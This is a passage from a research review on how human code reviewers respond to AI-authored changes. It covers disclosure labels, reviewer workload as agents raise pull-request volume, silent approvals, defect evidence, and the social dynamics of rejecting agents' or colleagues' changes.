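Switching was also easy, because both patches worked and the alternative was on the same page. Even so, participants kept the patch labelled as AI-made 83% of the time. A reviewer deciding on a real pull request rarely has a second, human-written fix beside it, and refusing the patch leaves the vulnerability open.

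This difference in task probably explains much of the disagreement with Singh and colleagues. A label can sway a choice between two patches of similar merit without making anyone refuse a revision they believe is right. The participants differed as well, since the whole effect came from students. The professionals made only 28 decisions under each label, too few to show whether experience protects against the bias. At the students' rate, they would have switched away from an AI-labelled patch about five times, and they did so twice.

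GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are old models by December 2026, but their age doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the labels were what varied. Participants' opinions of AI are also dated, since the sessions ran from May 2025 to January 2026. Someone used to stronger agents might be less concerned by the same disclosure, or might have learned to fear subtler mistakes.

### Ratings of the author

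Reviewers might accept a change and still think less of the person who submitted it. Gai, Hou and Tu (2025) found this at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent if they had used AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* that this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. It was 0.46 standard deviations among those reviewers and 0.02, practically zero, among adopters.

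Butler and colleagues then looked for the same penalty at Microsoft, where almost everyone uses AI. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. A header showed a fictional author's name, picture and rank, either Level 1 or Principal. The commit message ended with a sentence stating whether AI had assisted with the code. Rank and stated AI use varied independently, while the code stayed the same.

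The AI sentence changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.130 to 0.061). On the same scale, the overall penalty that Gai and colleagues found would be about −0.28, well outside that interval. Rank did affect the ratings, as the engineers rated the author's competence 0.178 standard deviations higher for the same code when the header said Principal, and also rated the code itself as better, more readable and more secure.

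Butler and colleagues used the rank result to estimate how much of a real-world gap could be bias. In more than two million code reviews at Google, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022) found that senior engineers had 62% lower odds of meeting heavy resistance than junior ones. That odds ratio of 0.38 converts to a difference of ln(0.38) × √3/π ≈ −0.53 standard deviations. The difference in the experiment, which held the code constant, was 0.178 standard deviations, so about a third of the gap at Google could be bias, and the rest would come from differences in the work. Butler and colleagues offer this only as an order of magnitude, because resistance to a change is not the same as a rating of competence. Nobody has yet made the equivalent estimate for AI-authored changes.

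The null result for AI is less solid than the sample size suggests, because the two labels were not equally easy to see. The rank was in a header that stayed on the screen, while the AI disclosure was one plain sentence in a short message. The researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed the disclosure, and anyone who missed it would appear unbiased in the data. Some participants did notice it. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the label said AI, compared with 7 of 236 otherwise.

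The sentence also described an engineer who had used AI as a tool, and reviewers may react differently to pull requests that name an agent as the author, as Copilot's do. The engineers at Microsoft gave ratings and comments but did not decide whether to merge anything.

Familiarity is still a reasonable explanation for the absence of a penalty, since 97.8% of these engineers generated code with AI themselves. It also fits the results from the Chinese company. However, neither study assigned people to become familiar with AI, and people who already think well of it are more likely to adopt it. Schilke and Reimann (2025) expect the penalty to last. In thirteen experiments, on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing, they found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. The effect was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who were favourable to technology.

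### Longer looks at labelled code

The verdict and the rating come at the end of a review. Two experiments recorded what happens before that.

Tang and colleagues (2024) had 28 students check and repair AI-generated code, and told only one of two groups where the code came from. According to Rahman and colleagues, knowing the origin increased some forms of checking and improved the students' performance. This is the only one of these experiments in which disclosure improved the work itself. The task may have helped, because a student repairing code keeps going until it works, so extra effort can improve the result, whereas a reviewer can stop whenever she feels satisfied.

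Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, studied the same question in code review, with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations who had seven years of experience on average. Each had up to ten minutes to review each of four Python files of about 77 lines, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. All of the code came from two popular open source projects, and people had written it before October 2021. In some files, a notice above certain lines attributed them to "CodeForgeAI", a tool the researchers had invented. The notice gave the supposed prompt and time of generation, and the editor highlighted the lines below it. Other participants saw the same lines without the notice or highlighting.

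The first measure was total fixation time, or how long participants' eyes rested on the relevant lines. The researchers modelled it with a gamma distribution, which suits positive, skewed data. In this model, the label multiplies the expected time by e^γ. The estimate of γ was 0.33 (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.56). Since e^0.33 is about 1.39, participants looked roughly 39% longer at labelled code, before the model's adjustments for particular pieces of code.

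Those adjustments matter because the extra time went mostly to the harder code. Participants spent 15 more seconds on a 25-line function, an increase of 60%, and about 20 seconds instead of 15 on six lines with nested conditions. The label made no meaningful difference on very short or simple pieces. A game developer told the researchers that strange complexity just looks strange in an AI's code, but suggests there is a reason for it when a colleague wrote the code.

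The second measure was saccade length, the distance the eyes jump between fixations. Shorter jumps suggest close reading rather than skimming. The label had no detectable effect on saccade length (estimate 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

That conclusion rests on a narrow idea of thoroughness. A reviewer who reads a function a second time at the same pace may catch something she missed, even though her eyes make jumps of the same length. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues (2017) in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more of the faults. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four of their own files but chose not to score whether participants found them, so nobody knows whether the extra seconds were of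 any use.

It is also unclear what caused them. The notice came with highlighting, which draws attention by itself, and with a prompt, which 14 of the 32 participants said they used. Five of the 14 treated the prompt as a requirement and went back and forth to check the code against it. Seven read it first, as documentation, and two did both. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which the unlabelled version didn't include.

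A label can also draw reviewers' attention away from the code. Bertram and colleagues (2020) found that reviewers looked more at the tests and less at the code when they believed a machine had written the patch. The files in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues had no tests. In a real pull request, a reviewer might have looked at the tests first, even if the agent had written them.

### What reviewers say about their own scrutiny

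Of the 32 practitioners, 20 told Khojah and colleagues they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code", said an engineer with 12 years of experience. These 20 still tended to give the labelled lines or the prompt some extra attention, as a quick, instinctive check for obvious problems. Many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the researchers' measure did not show that they had.

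The other 12 said they had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI expected sound logic and untidy code, so they concentrated on style and consistency, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. A reviewer with too much faith in the agent's logic would therefore pay less attention to an error such as a double charge.

Code reviewers are generally poor at reporting what they pay attention to. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Ford and colleagues (2019) in which every participant looked at the profile picture on a pull request, but only 2% reported doing so. In the patch experiment by Iannone and colleagues, 271 of the 372 explanations that participants gave after the disclosure did not mention who had made the patches. In 25 of those 271 cases, the participant switched anyway. Some of these switches probably came from reconsidering the code rather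 than from hidden bias. None of the participants who insisted that the origin made no difference to them switched, so their claim was true as far as anyone could check.

The mismatch is more serious when it concerns doubt. Many respondents in the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they would block an AI-authored change if they had no time to settle a doubt about it. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, which is where doubt should be greatest, and the AI label did not detectably reduce these errors. The two studies involved different people and tasks, but a reviewer who can no longer follow a complicated function may not realise that she has anything to doubt, and so may see no reason to block the change.

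These results don't contradict each other. A reviewer could see an AI label on the sales-tax refactor, decide to be strict, and spend 40% longer on the function. If she never considers the case of three items at 99 cents each, she will still approve the refactor. A survey would show a higher standard and an eye tracker would show more attention, but her verdict would be the same.

### What to put on the label

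An "AI-generated" notice alone is weak protection against bad code. No experiment with reviewers has shown that it helps them catch more faults, and Singh and colleagues, who provide the best evidence on decisions to accept or reject code, found no supported effect. A team that adds the notice and relaxes another check because it assumes reviewers will now be careful could well end up with less protection than before.

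The opposite worry, that a label makes reviewers undervalue good code, also has limited support. Iannone and colleagues found a real penalty, but mostly among students who had an equally good alternative available. The risk to the submitter's reputation depends more on the workplace. Where few colleagues use AI, an engineer who discloses it may lose standing, and Gai and colleagues warn that compulsory disclosure could fall hardest on already disadvantaged groups. Butler and colleagues kept the gender of their fictional authors ambiguous, so their reassuring result doesn't address that warning. Because rank biased their participants more than AI use did, they also suggest asking which facts about an author a review tool should display. Most reviews would lose little if the tool hid rank, but hiding AI use would do more harm because teams also need that information for purposes such as deciding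 who answers for a change or comparing how well different agents' code holds up.

The prompt is the most promising addition to a label that would otherwise carry only a name, because it gives the reviewer some of the intent she would otherwise have to reconstruct. In the payment example, a prompt that reads "retry failed charges up to three times" shows at once that nobody asked the agent to prevent duplicates. Khojah and colleagues recommend storing prompts as metadata that reviewers can open on demand, rather than as comments in the code. For work that took many exchanges with an agent, they would keep the whole conversation, though few reviewers will read a long one. The patch experiment suggests that explanations may help too. Before participants learned where the fixes came from, a one-point advantage on a five-point scale in how well they understood a fix multiplied the odds that they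 would choose it by about 2.5.

Instructions on the label would also help. Khojah and colleagues found that company policies often tell engineers to be careful with generated code without specifying what careful means, so each reviewer improvises. A label could name the check that a particular change needs, such as comparing last month's invoices under the old and new tax code. No experiment has yet compared a label like this with one that gives no instructions, and doing so would be more useful than another comparison of "human" and "AI" labels.

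The finding on complexity suggests a different kind of warning. Singh and colleagues recommend that review tools flag complex code, whoever wrote it, and encourage reviewers to slow down there. This flag would remain useful as agents write more of the code, whereas an AI label on nearly every pull request wouldn't help reviewers decide which ones need the most time. A team could also ask submitters to simplify or split complex changes before anyone reviews them.

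## How rising volume makes review shallower

A flag on complex code can show a reviewer which parts need closer reading, but the reviewer still needs time to read them. Agents can increase the number of changes much faster than a team can add people who know how to judge them.

### A team with 540 minutes a day

Reviewers can keep up with incoming changes only if

n × m ≤ r × h

where n is the number of changes that arrive per day, m is the minutes each one needs, r is the number of reviewers and h is the minutes per day each reviewer can spend on review.

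Suppose a team has six reviewers with 90 minutes a day each, or 540 minutes in total. If 15 changes arrive every day and each needs 30 minutes, the work takes 450 minutes and fits. Then the developers start using agents, and 30 changes arrive every day, which need 900 minutes.

The team could divide its 540 minutes equally, which leaves 18 minutes for each change. It could also keep spending 30 minutes on each change, review 18 a day and let the backlog grow by 12 a day. After 20 working days, 240 changes would be waiting, and a change joining the queue would wait more than 13 working days for a reviewer. Or the team could review 18 changes properly and merge the other 12 unread. The average would still be 18 minutes per change, but reviewers would have no chance of catching a fault in those 12.

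Before examining a change, a reviewer has to work out what it is for and how the surrounding code behaves. If that takes 10 minutes, cutting the total review time by 40%, from 30 minutes to 18, cuts the time left for examining the change itself by 60%, from 20 minutes to 8.

The number of reviewers can also overstate review capacity. If only two of the six reviewers understand the payment service, they have 180 minutes a day between them for payment changes, enough to review six changes, however much time the other four reviewers can spare.

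Faults that reviewers miss create more work later. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes an invented software team whose first report after adopting AI looks encouraging. A second report, six months later, shows longer review queues and senior engineers busy repairing code that had looked fine. If one in ten of the team's accepted changes needs a later fix, and one in ten of those fixes needs another, 30 changes a day become about 33.

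A backlog is easy to notice because developers ask about every waiting change, but hurried reading leaves hardly any trace. An approval after 8 minutes of reading looks the same in the records as one after 20.

### Growth at Meta and Stripe

In figures published by Meta, Adams and colleagues report that significant lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% in a year, and diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Over the same year, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

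Multiplying the two increases gives 2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1, so each developer might be producing about three times as many lines as a year earlier. If reading time grew in proportion to lines, the invented team's 450 minutes of work would become about 1,400, but the team would still have only 540 minutes available.

That is closer to a worst case than an estimate. The figure for lines covers only diffs that people landed, while the figure for diffs per developer may cover a wider set. Meta lets software approve and land some low-risk diffs automatically. If those tend to be small, removing them raises the average size of the rest even if nobody writes larger changes. A few enormous diffs could also raise the average. Lines are a poor measure of reading time, since 200 lines of repetitive test data may need less attention than ten lines that retry a payment. The product of the two figures shows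 that the amount of code is growing quickly, but it doesn't measure how much more time reviewers need or how much they spend.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that every week the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests in which agents wrote all of the code. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 650 hours, the full working week of about 16 people.

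### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

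The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers each submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, even though the easiest way to meet such a target would be to cut the same work into smaller pieces.

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. He and colleagues conclude that the load per reviewer doubled, but their calculation includes pull requests that no person reviewed. Without those, the number each reviewer handled probably rose by about 60%.

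The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues also separated human reviews with a written comment from "silent" approvals without one. The table applies their approximate percentages to 100 pull requests from the earlier period and the corresponding 310 from the later period.

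| Human review | Earlier share | Later share | Out of 100 earlier | Out of 310 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50% | 50% | 50 | 155 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

(The last column adds up to slightly more than 310 because the shares are rounded.)

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month both before and after the increase, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Nearly all the extra human reviewing therefore left no sign of what the reviewers had examined.

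The company was an unusually favourable place for AI. Its engineers could spend without limit on coding tools, and it had publicly committed to a numerical target. Other companies may see smaller increases in volume and less strain on reviewers.

### When an approval records no examination

An approval without comments is weak evidence that nobody read the code. A reviewer who reads a good change carefully may have nothing to add, and half of the company's pull requests already received approvals without comments before the volume rose. An automated reviewer may have already raised the small points. Some colleagues settle their questions in chat instead of on the pull request.

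Reviewers treated AI-authored changes no more lightly than others. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the June 2025 order, those labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than the others, took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge, and were no less likely to receive a human review. This fits what practitioners say about expecting more of AI-authored code. But by April 2026 about 90% of all pull requests carried the AI label, so giving each a little more attention would have required far more reviewers than the company had.

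An approval can also cover code that the reviewer never saw, if an agent pushes new commits afterwards, as in the earlier retry example. High volume probably makes such edits more common, because merging more changes in a day creates more conflicts with changes that reviewers have already approved. A person or an agent then has to edit the approved code to resolve the conflict. A count of reviewed pull requests would still include the edited one, although nobody had reviewed its final version.

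Rahman and colleagues report that Duma and colleagues, in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), found that many AI-generated pull requests go unreviewed and that automated agents do much of the reviewing on the rest. People who take part are often steering the agent rather than independently judging its code. For example, a developer who leaves a comment telling an agent to fix a failing test may not have read the code. Counting human comments can therefore overstate how much reviewing people do, particularly when an agent is the listed author.

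A pull request can go unreviewed for good reason. Someone working alone on a small project has no colleague to ask, and a team may have decided that certain changes don't need a reviewer. The risk is greater where a company's policy depends on a second person having read everything, or where its customers assume that someone has.

Overloaded reviewers don't always approve changes. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Afroz and colleagues of 294 open source repositories under growing pressure from AI-generated contributions. The merge rate for people who contributed only once was about 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. A volunteer maintainer can close a stranger's pull request with little explanation, but it is much harder to do that to a colleague who needs the change soon.

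### Slower reviews with more comments

The best evidence against a general slide into rubber-stamping comes from a much larger group of companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The data combine code activity, calendars and records from Jira, a task-management program. Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at companies that had just adopted them with changes over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted them. This is more reliable than a before-and-after comparison, provided the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way.

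In the August 2026 version of their paper, coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. An update in November covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and extends the data to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises its results:

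- Pull requests rose by 35.7% and lines of code by 44%, but completed Jira tasks by only 13.7%, an increase of borderline statistical significance.
- The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer.
- Comments per change rose by 38.6%.
- Firms moved people towards review, with an estimated 43.4% more labour going into reviewing and 22.7% less into coding.

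Woodruff, who writes about software design, had argued two days earlier that most teams respond to the rising volume of code by rubber-stamping it. He withdrew the claim after reading the update.

The labour figures help explain why these firms fared better than the one He and colleagues studied. Dividing 1.434 by 1.357 gives about 6% more review labour per pull request, and the average pull request also contained about 6% more lines. If the estimates are accurate enough to divide, reviewers had roughly as much time per line as before, and both sides of the capacity formula grew together. At the company with the doubling target, volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so increasing review labour to match would have been much harder.

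The Jellyfish results don't rule out shallow reviews. A review that lasts two days may include only ten minutes of reading, and the average number of comments can rise while more changes get none. This happened at He and colleagues' company, where the average number of human comments per pull request rose after the June 2025 order while the share of pull requests with a commented review fell by almost half. Woodruff adds that companies willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

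Findings on revisions also differ. Rahman and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference. Each extra round adds review time, so a company that plans only for the first reading will set aside too little.

The update also gives a reason hiring may not help quickly. People already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A new engineer adds little review capacity until she has learned the system, and someone who knows it has to spend time teaching her.

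Chen and Stratton also simulated the years to 2031. According to Woodruff, software output rises by 57.8% if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding does. He expects managers to find the larger number tempting. They could speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or they could lower the standard for approval. A dashboard of average time to approval would show the same improvement either way.

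### What reviewers say about the load

The records from these companies don show how reviewing feels. Newman and colleagues, whose findings on learning appeared earlier, asked about this directly. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads, and used the interviews to write a survey. Between 29 July and 21 August 2026, they emailed the survey to 28,130 people at the same company who had recently commented on code, and 2,590 gave usable answers.

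Each respondent saw only some of the questions. For each problem in the table, 638 to 905 people said how often they ran into it, and 242 to 317 said whether it had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding arrived.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The evidence of testing was inadequate | 40% | 34% | 34% |
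| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Reviewing affected the reviewer's other work | 28% | 32% | 21% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |

More than half (56%) said it had become harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, while 22% said it had become easier. The same share (56%) felt more mentally drained by reviewing than before, and 24% disagreed. Just over half (53%) had less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee said that a switch flipped and "I no longer had patience to sit and read line ...".

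Many more of these people said that missing context in descriptions had become rarer than said it had become more common, and they were evenly split on the evidence of testing. This makes it harder to dismiss their other answers as general irritation with AI.

The survey answers are based on memory and impressions, and people who began reviewing before agents existed may not accurately remember how thorough they were then. A reviewer may also fall further short of the review she wanted because she now wants a more thorough one. About 9% of the people invited took part, and those with the worst backlogs may have been the most eager to answer or the least able to spare the time. In another part of the survey, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviewing and 4% said it had made it worse, although people who used AI to review reported no less difficulty keeping up. Both sets of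 answers could be right if AI helps reviewers with each change they look at but they have too many changes to review.

The interviews also suggest why each change may now need more review time. Reviewers used to read less closely when a trusted colleague had written the code. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's work, because he can't tell how much of it the author wrote or understood. If half of the invented team's changes used to come from trusted authors and took 15 minutes each, reviewing them as closely as the rest would add 15 minutes to each, even if the total number of changes stayed the same.

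The capacity formula counts every minute as equally useful, so it ignores fatigue. The last of a reviewer's 90 minutes is probably less useful than the first, particularly if she has spent the rest on large changes that their authors couldn't explain. Newman and colleagues measured how drained people felt but not how many faults they missed as a result, so how much fatigue weakens review is unknown.

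### Whether more defects get through

If people read less of the code, more faults ought to reach customers. The evidence so far doesn't establish that they do.

At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. The share didn't rise for individual developers after they began using AI, either. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-authored changes soon after merging them. In the following week or two, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a pull request for a new feature.

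This result does count against the alarm, but a revert rate leaves out a lot. A company that merges about three times as many changes has more to undo, even at a slightly lower rate. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, and He and colleagues could not tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones.

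Before anyone reverts a change, someone has to notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to revert rather than patch. The sales-tax refactor that overcharges by a cent might stay in place for months. Tracing a fault may also take longer if fewer people have read the code, which would keep the revert rate low even though faults remained.

A steady rate can also hide worse reviewing. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes contain a fault and reviewers catch 10, so 10 get through. Later, because the code improves or automated checks remove some faults first, only 15 faulty changes reach the reviewers. If they now catch 5, then 10 still get through, although the reviewers' success rate has fallen from a half to a third. Something like this could have happened at He and colleagues' company, where automated review spread to most pull requests over the same months.

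Chen and Stratton's November results are also partly reassuring. Woodruff reports no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents. But the paper has no data on outages, and one of the 21 engineers interviewed for it described outages caused by AI-generated commits. That engineer's company then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code.

The *AI Engineering Report 2026* from Faros, another seller of engineering analytics, instead describes declining quality and accelerating incidents. According to *Vibe Coding*, Faros's data cover 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, and review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. Faros compared each company with its own past, so other changes at those companies could explain part of the increase. It also has a commercial interest in persuading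 managers that they need better measurements. Even if AI caused the entire increase in incidents, it could have done so by producing worse code, without any decline in reviewing.

Rahman and colleagues cite research from before coding agents in which review coverage, participation and expertise were associated with the number of defects after release. This makes it plausible that shallower review harms software quality, but the research covered code that people wrote, and projects that review carefully may also be careful in other ways.

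None of these studies varied reviewers' workload. A large company could limit the daily load of randomly chosen reviewers, leave the others' load unchanged, and track the faults that appear over the following year in the changes each group reviewed.

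## How rejecting a machine's change differs from rejecting a colleague's

A reviewer who finds a fault in a change still has to reject it. Rejecting a colleague's change means telling him that his work isn't good enough, usually in a thread the rest of the team can read, and the reviewer may soon need his approval for a change of her own. Rejecting an agent's change involves less of this social pressure, though how much less depends largely on whether a person submitted it.

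### What a refusal does between colleagues

For *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review*, Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020) interviewed 14 developers at Google and surveyed 1,317. They studied "pushback", which they define as the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. An ordinary refusal doesn't count as pushback, but reviewers who are right about the code can still cause it by how they word their objections. The researchers asked about five feelings: interpersonal conflict, frustration, a negative attitude to future reviews, and the sense that the reviewer had withheld acceptance for too long or had demanded excessive changes.

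Interviewees who had received aggressive comments described shock, self-doubt and sometimes guilt or shame. They asked teammates for a second opinion, or brought in a manager or an expert to settle the matter. Some later avoided the reviewer, or any project involving the same code. Others explained their next change more fully, or got to know new reviewers before sending them anything. Pushback was fairly rare, and all 14 interviewees found code review helpful.

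At Google, refusing a colleague's change usually leads to negotiation, because almost all the code that people review there eventually merges. At the median, a change took 4 minutes of active reviewing, 13 minutes of the author's time from review to merge, and three rounds of comments. The slowest tenth of changes took at least 48 minutes of reviewing, 112 minutes of the author's time or nine rounds. Egelman and colleagues used these higher thresholds to predict pushback. The thresholds caught most of the reviews that had left someone feeling bad, but they also flagged many that had not, since a review can take a long time because the reviewer is patiently teaching the author.

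Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that the amount of pushback code authors received at Google varied with their gender, race or ethnicity, and age. They estimate that the extra pushback takes more than 1,000 engineer hours a day.

In *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 22 developers, who saw conflict as a normal part of the job and as useful if the people involved resolved it constructively. The researchers use a definition of interpersonal conflict that combines disagreement, negative emotion and interference with someone's goals. They also cite Bosu and colleagues, who found that developers form impressions of their teammates during review and that these impressions affect later collaboration.

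Refusing the retry rule, the earlier example of a change that can charge customers twice, could have all of these effects. If the reviewer explains the double charge well, the rule's author learns how the bank behaves and may ask her before he writes the next payment change. If she is scornful, he may send that change to someone who knows less about payments.

### Refusing an agent that works alone

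Suppose instead that an agent works through the payment team's bug reports overnight and opens a pull request for each one. The reviewer disagrees with the code for the same reason, but she doesn't have to consider a colleague's feelings. Her refusal still interferes with people's goals, because customers keep seeing failed payments and whoever set up the agent has paid for work that the team won't use. The agent can submit a second version within minutes, but nobody learns from her explanation unless a colleague reads it or someone stores it where the agent will load it next time.

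Reviewers often reject agents' pull requests without explanation. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests that agents wrote for popular open source projects. In 33.1% they found no visible reason for the rejection. Another 35.7% had clearly failed, for example because tests broke or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. The remaining 31.2% were duplicates, abandoned experiments, changes overtaken by other work and similar cases, where the rejection wasn't evidence about the quality of the code.

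Maintainers may close a machine's change without comment because they don't bother to explain themselves to a machine. But they also close human-written changes without comment, and Peralta and colleagues had no comparison group of those. Some of the reasons may also have been given in a chat or meeting that left no record on GitHub.

The negotiation that is normal at Google was also rare in this sample. Of 364 merged pull requests, only 28 (7.7%) included reviewer feedback followed by a revision from the agent. In another 28, reviewers committed the corrections themselves. Finishing a colleague's work can seem high-handed and deprives the colleague of practice, but neither concern applies to an agent. Most of the remaining pull requests were merged with no visible feedback.

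Reviewers gave feedback or added commits to 29 of 49 merged pull requests from Copilot, but to only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same collection of pull requests, suggests why. It found that the median Codex pull request was merged or closed after 0.02 hours, or about a minute. That leaves no time to negotiate changes, so the developer who started the agent had probably judged the work before the pull request existed. Any refusals would have happened in a private session that these researchers couldn't see.

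Watanabe and colleagues also used software to classify the tone of 24,813 human comments on five agents' pull requests. Cursor's descriptions contained unusually many polite words such as "please" and "thank", yet its pull requests drew the highest share of negative comments. They also had the second-highest merge rate, at 65%. Negative comments often concerned presentation, and people merged the code anyway. This shows that a negative comment is a poor sign that a pull request will be rejected. It doesn't show that politeness annoys reviewers, because the agents worked on different tasks in different projects.

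### Refusing a colleague who submits an agent's work

More often, perhaps, a developer has asked an agent for the change and submitted it under his own name. A person then receives the rejection, but the reviewer can't easily tell how much work that person did. The developer may have typed one sentence, or spent two days testing and rewriting what the agent produced.

Newman and colleagues asked 322 developers how exchanges between code reviewers and authors had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived. 31% agreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally, 12% disagreed, and more than half took neither side. These answers are reviewers' guesses about authors' feelings, so they would miss annoyance that authors hide well.

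In interviews, some reviewers said they felt freer to raise minor points about AI-written code, or had stopped adjusting their tone. They suggested that authors feel less ownership of code they didn't write. A reviewer who has also used AI can disclaim her criticism. One interviewee imagined telling an author that "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me", and the author replying that he doesn't know why the AI wrote it that way. This spares both some embarrassment, but it leaves nobody to argue about whether the retry rule is safe. The submitter may still have to answer for the rule if it merges.

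The effect on teaching looks larger. In the same group, 62% said their review interactions feel less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee, who used to see review as a way to train good engineers, described himself as "just a pass through back to these LLMs". Another tried to coach an agent through the author, who passed the comments along, but the agent never got the change right and nobody learned anything from the review.

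Rahman and colleagues heard similar accounts in their survey. Of 195 people who gave a substantive answer about communication, 27.7% described a more transactional tone with AI-authored changes, one that was blunter, closer to a checklist, and with less explanation. One wrote that human reviews require empathy but that with AI "I can be totally blunt". Almost as many (24.6%) described little difference, or an improvement, when a person they trusted took responsibility for the generated code.

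The tone therefore seems to depend less on who typed the code than on whether the reviewer can see that a person made an effort. In another question, 57% of 128 usable answers described reciprocity, with reviewers giving more time and detail to people who had visibly worked on a change. For changes that seemed to come straight from a prompt, 45% described a colder style of reviewing. One respondent saw such a change as "a document to audit rather than a collaboration to participate in". Rahman and colleagues also asked when reviewers feel most obliged to treat a submitter with care. The most common answers concerned visible effort, newcomers and people who wanted to learn.

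Reviewers can reasonably save time by explaining less when they reject an agent's change, but this can go wrong. A new engineer who has struggled with a retry rule for two days may submit the same neat code and fluent description as someone who spent two minutes on it. If the reviewer replies with a curt list of faults meant for the agent, the person who most needed an explanation doesn't get one. He could prevent this by writing what he tried and what he is unsure of, if somebody has told him that reviewers look for it.

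Records of actual comments don't show the decline in teaching as clearly. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the opening comments of review conversations from 300 open source projects by purpose. Comments that passed on knowledge, such as a project convention or a pointer to existing code, made up 4–6% of human reviewers' comments on both human-written and agent-written changes.

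The two findings are compatible. A reviewer who tells an agent that somebody has renamed a class has passed on knowledge by this definition, even if no person learns from it. The developers in Newman and colleagues' survey were describing whether an exchange felt like mentoring, which requires someone to mentor. Zhong and colleagues did find that requests for clarification made up a much larger share of human reviewers' comments on human-written code (31%) than on agents' code (17%). People may ask an agent fewer questions about its intentions because they don't expect a useful answer.

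### Dismissing an AI reviewer's suggestion

The roles reverse when an automated reviewer comments on a developer's own code and he decides whether to act on the comments. Ignoring a colleague's comment would be rude, and she might withhold her approval, but he can usually dismiss the tool's by doing nothing. The tool doesn't learn from the dismissal unless someone changes its instructions, though the developer may learn from working out why the comment is wrong.

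Sometimes a colleague is still involved. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 23% of those who used AI for reviewing had let it post unedited comments automatically, and 13% had posted unedited AI comments by hand. One interviewee's agent left many comments of doubtful value on a colleague's pull request. He was embarrassed, and admitted that he tends to take such comments personally when he receives them.

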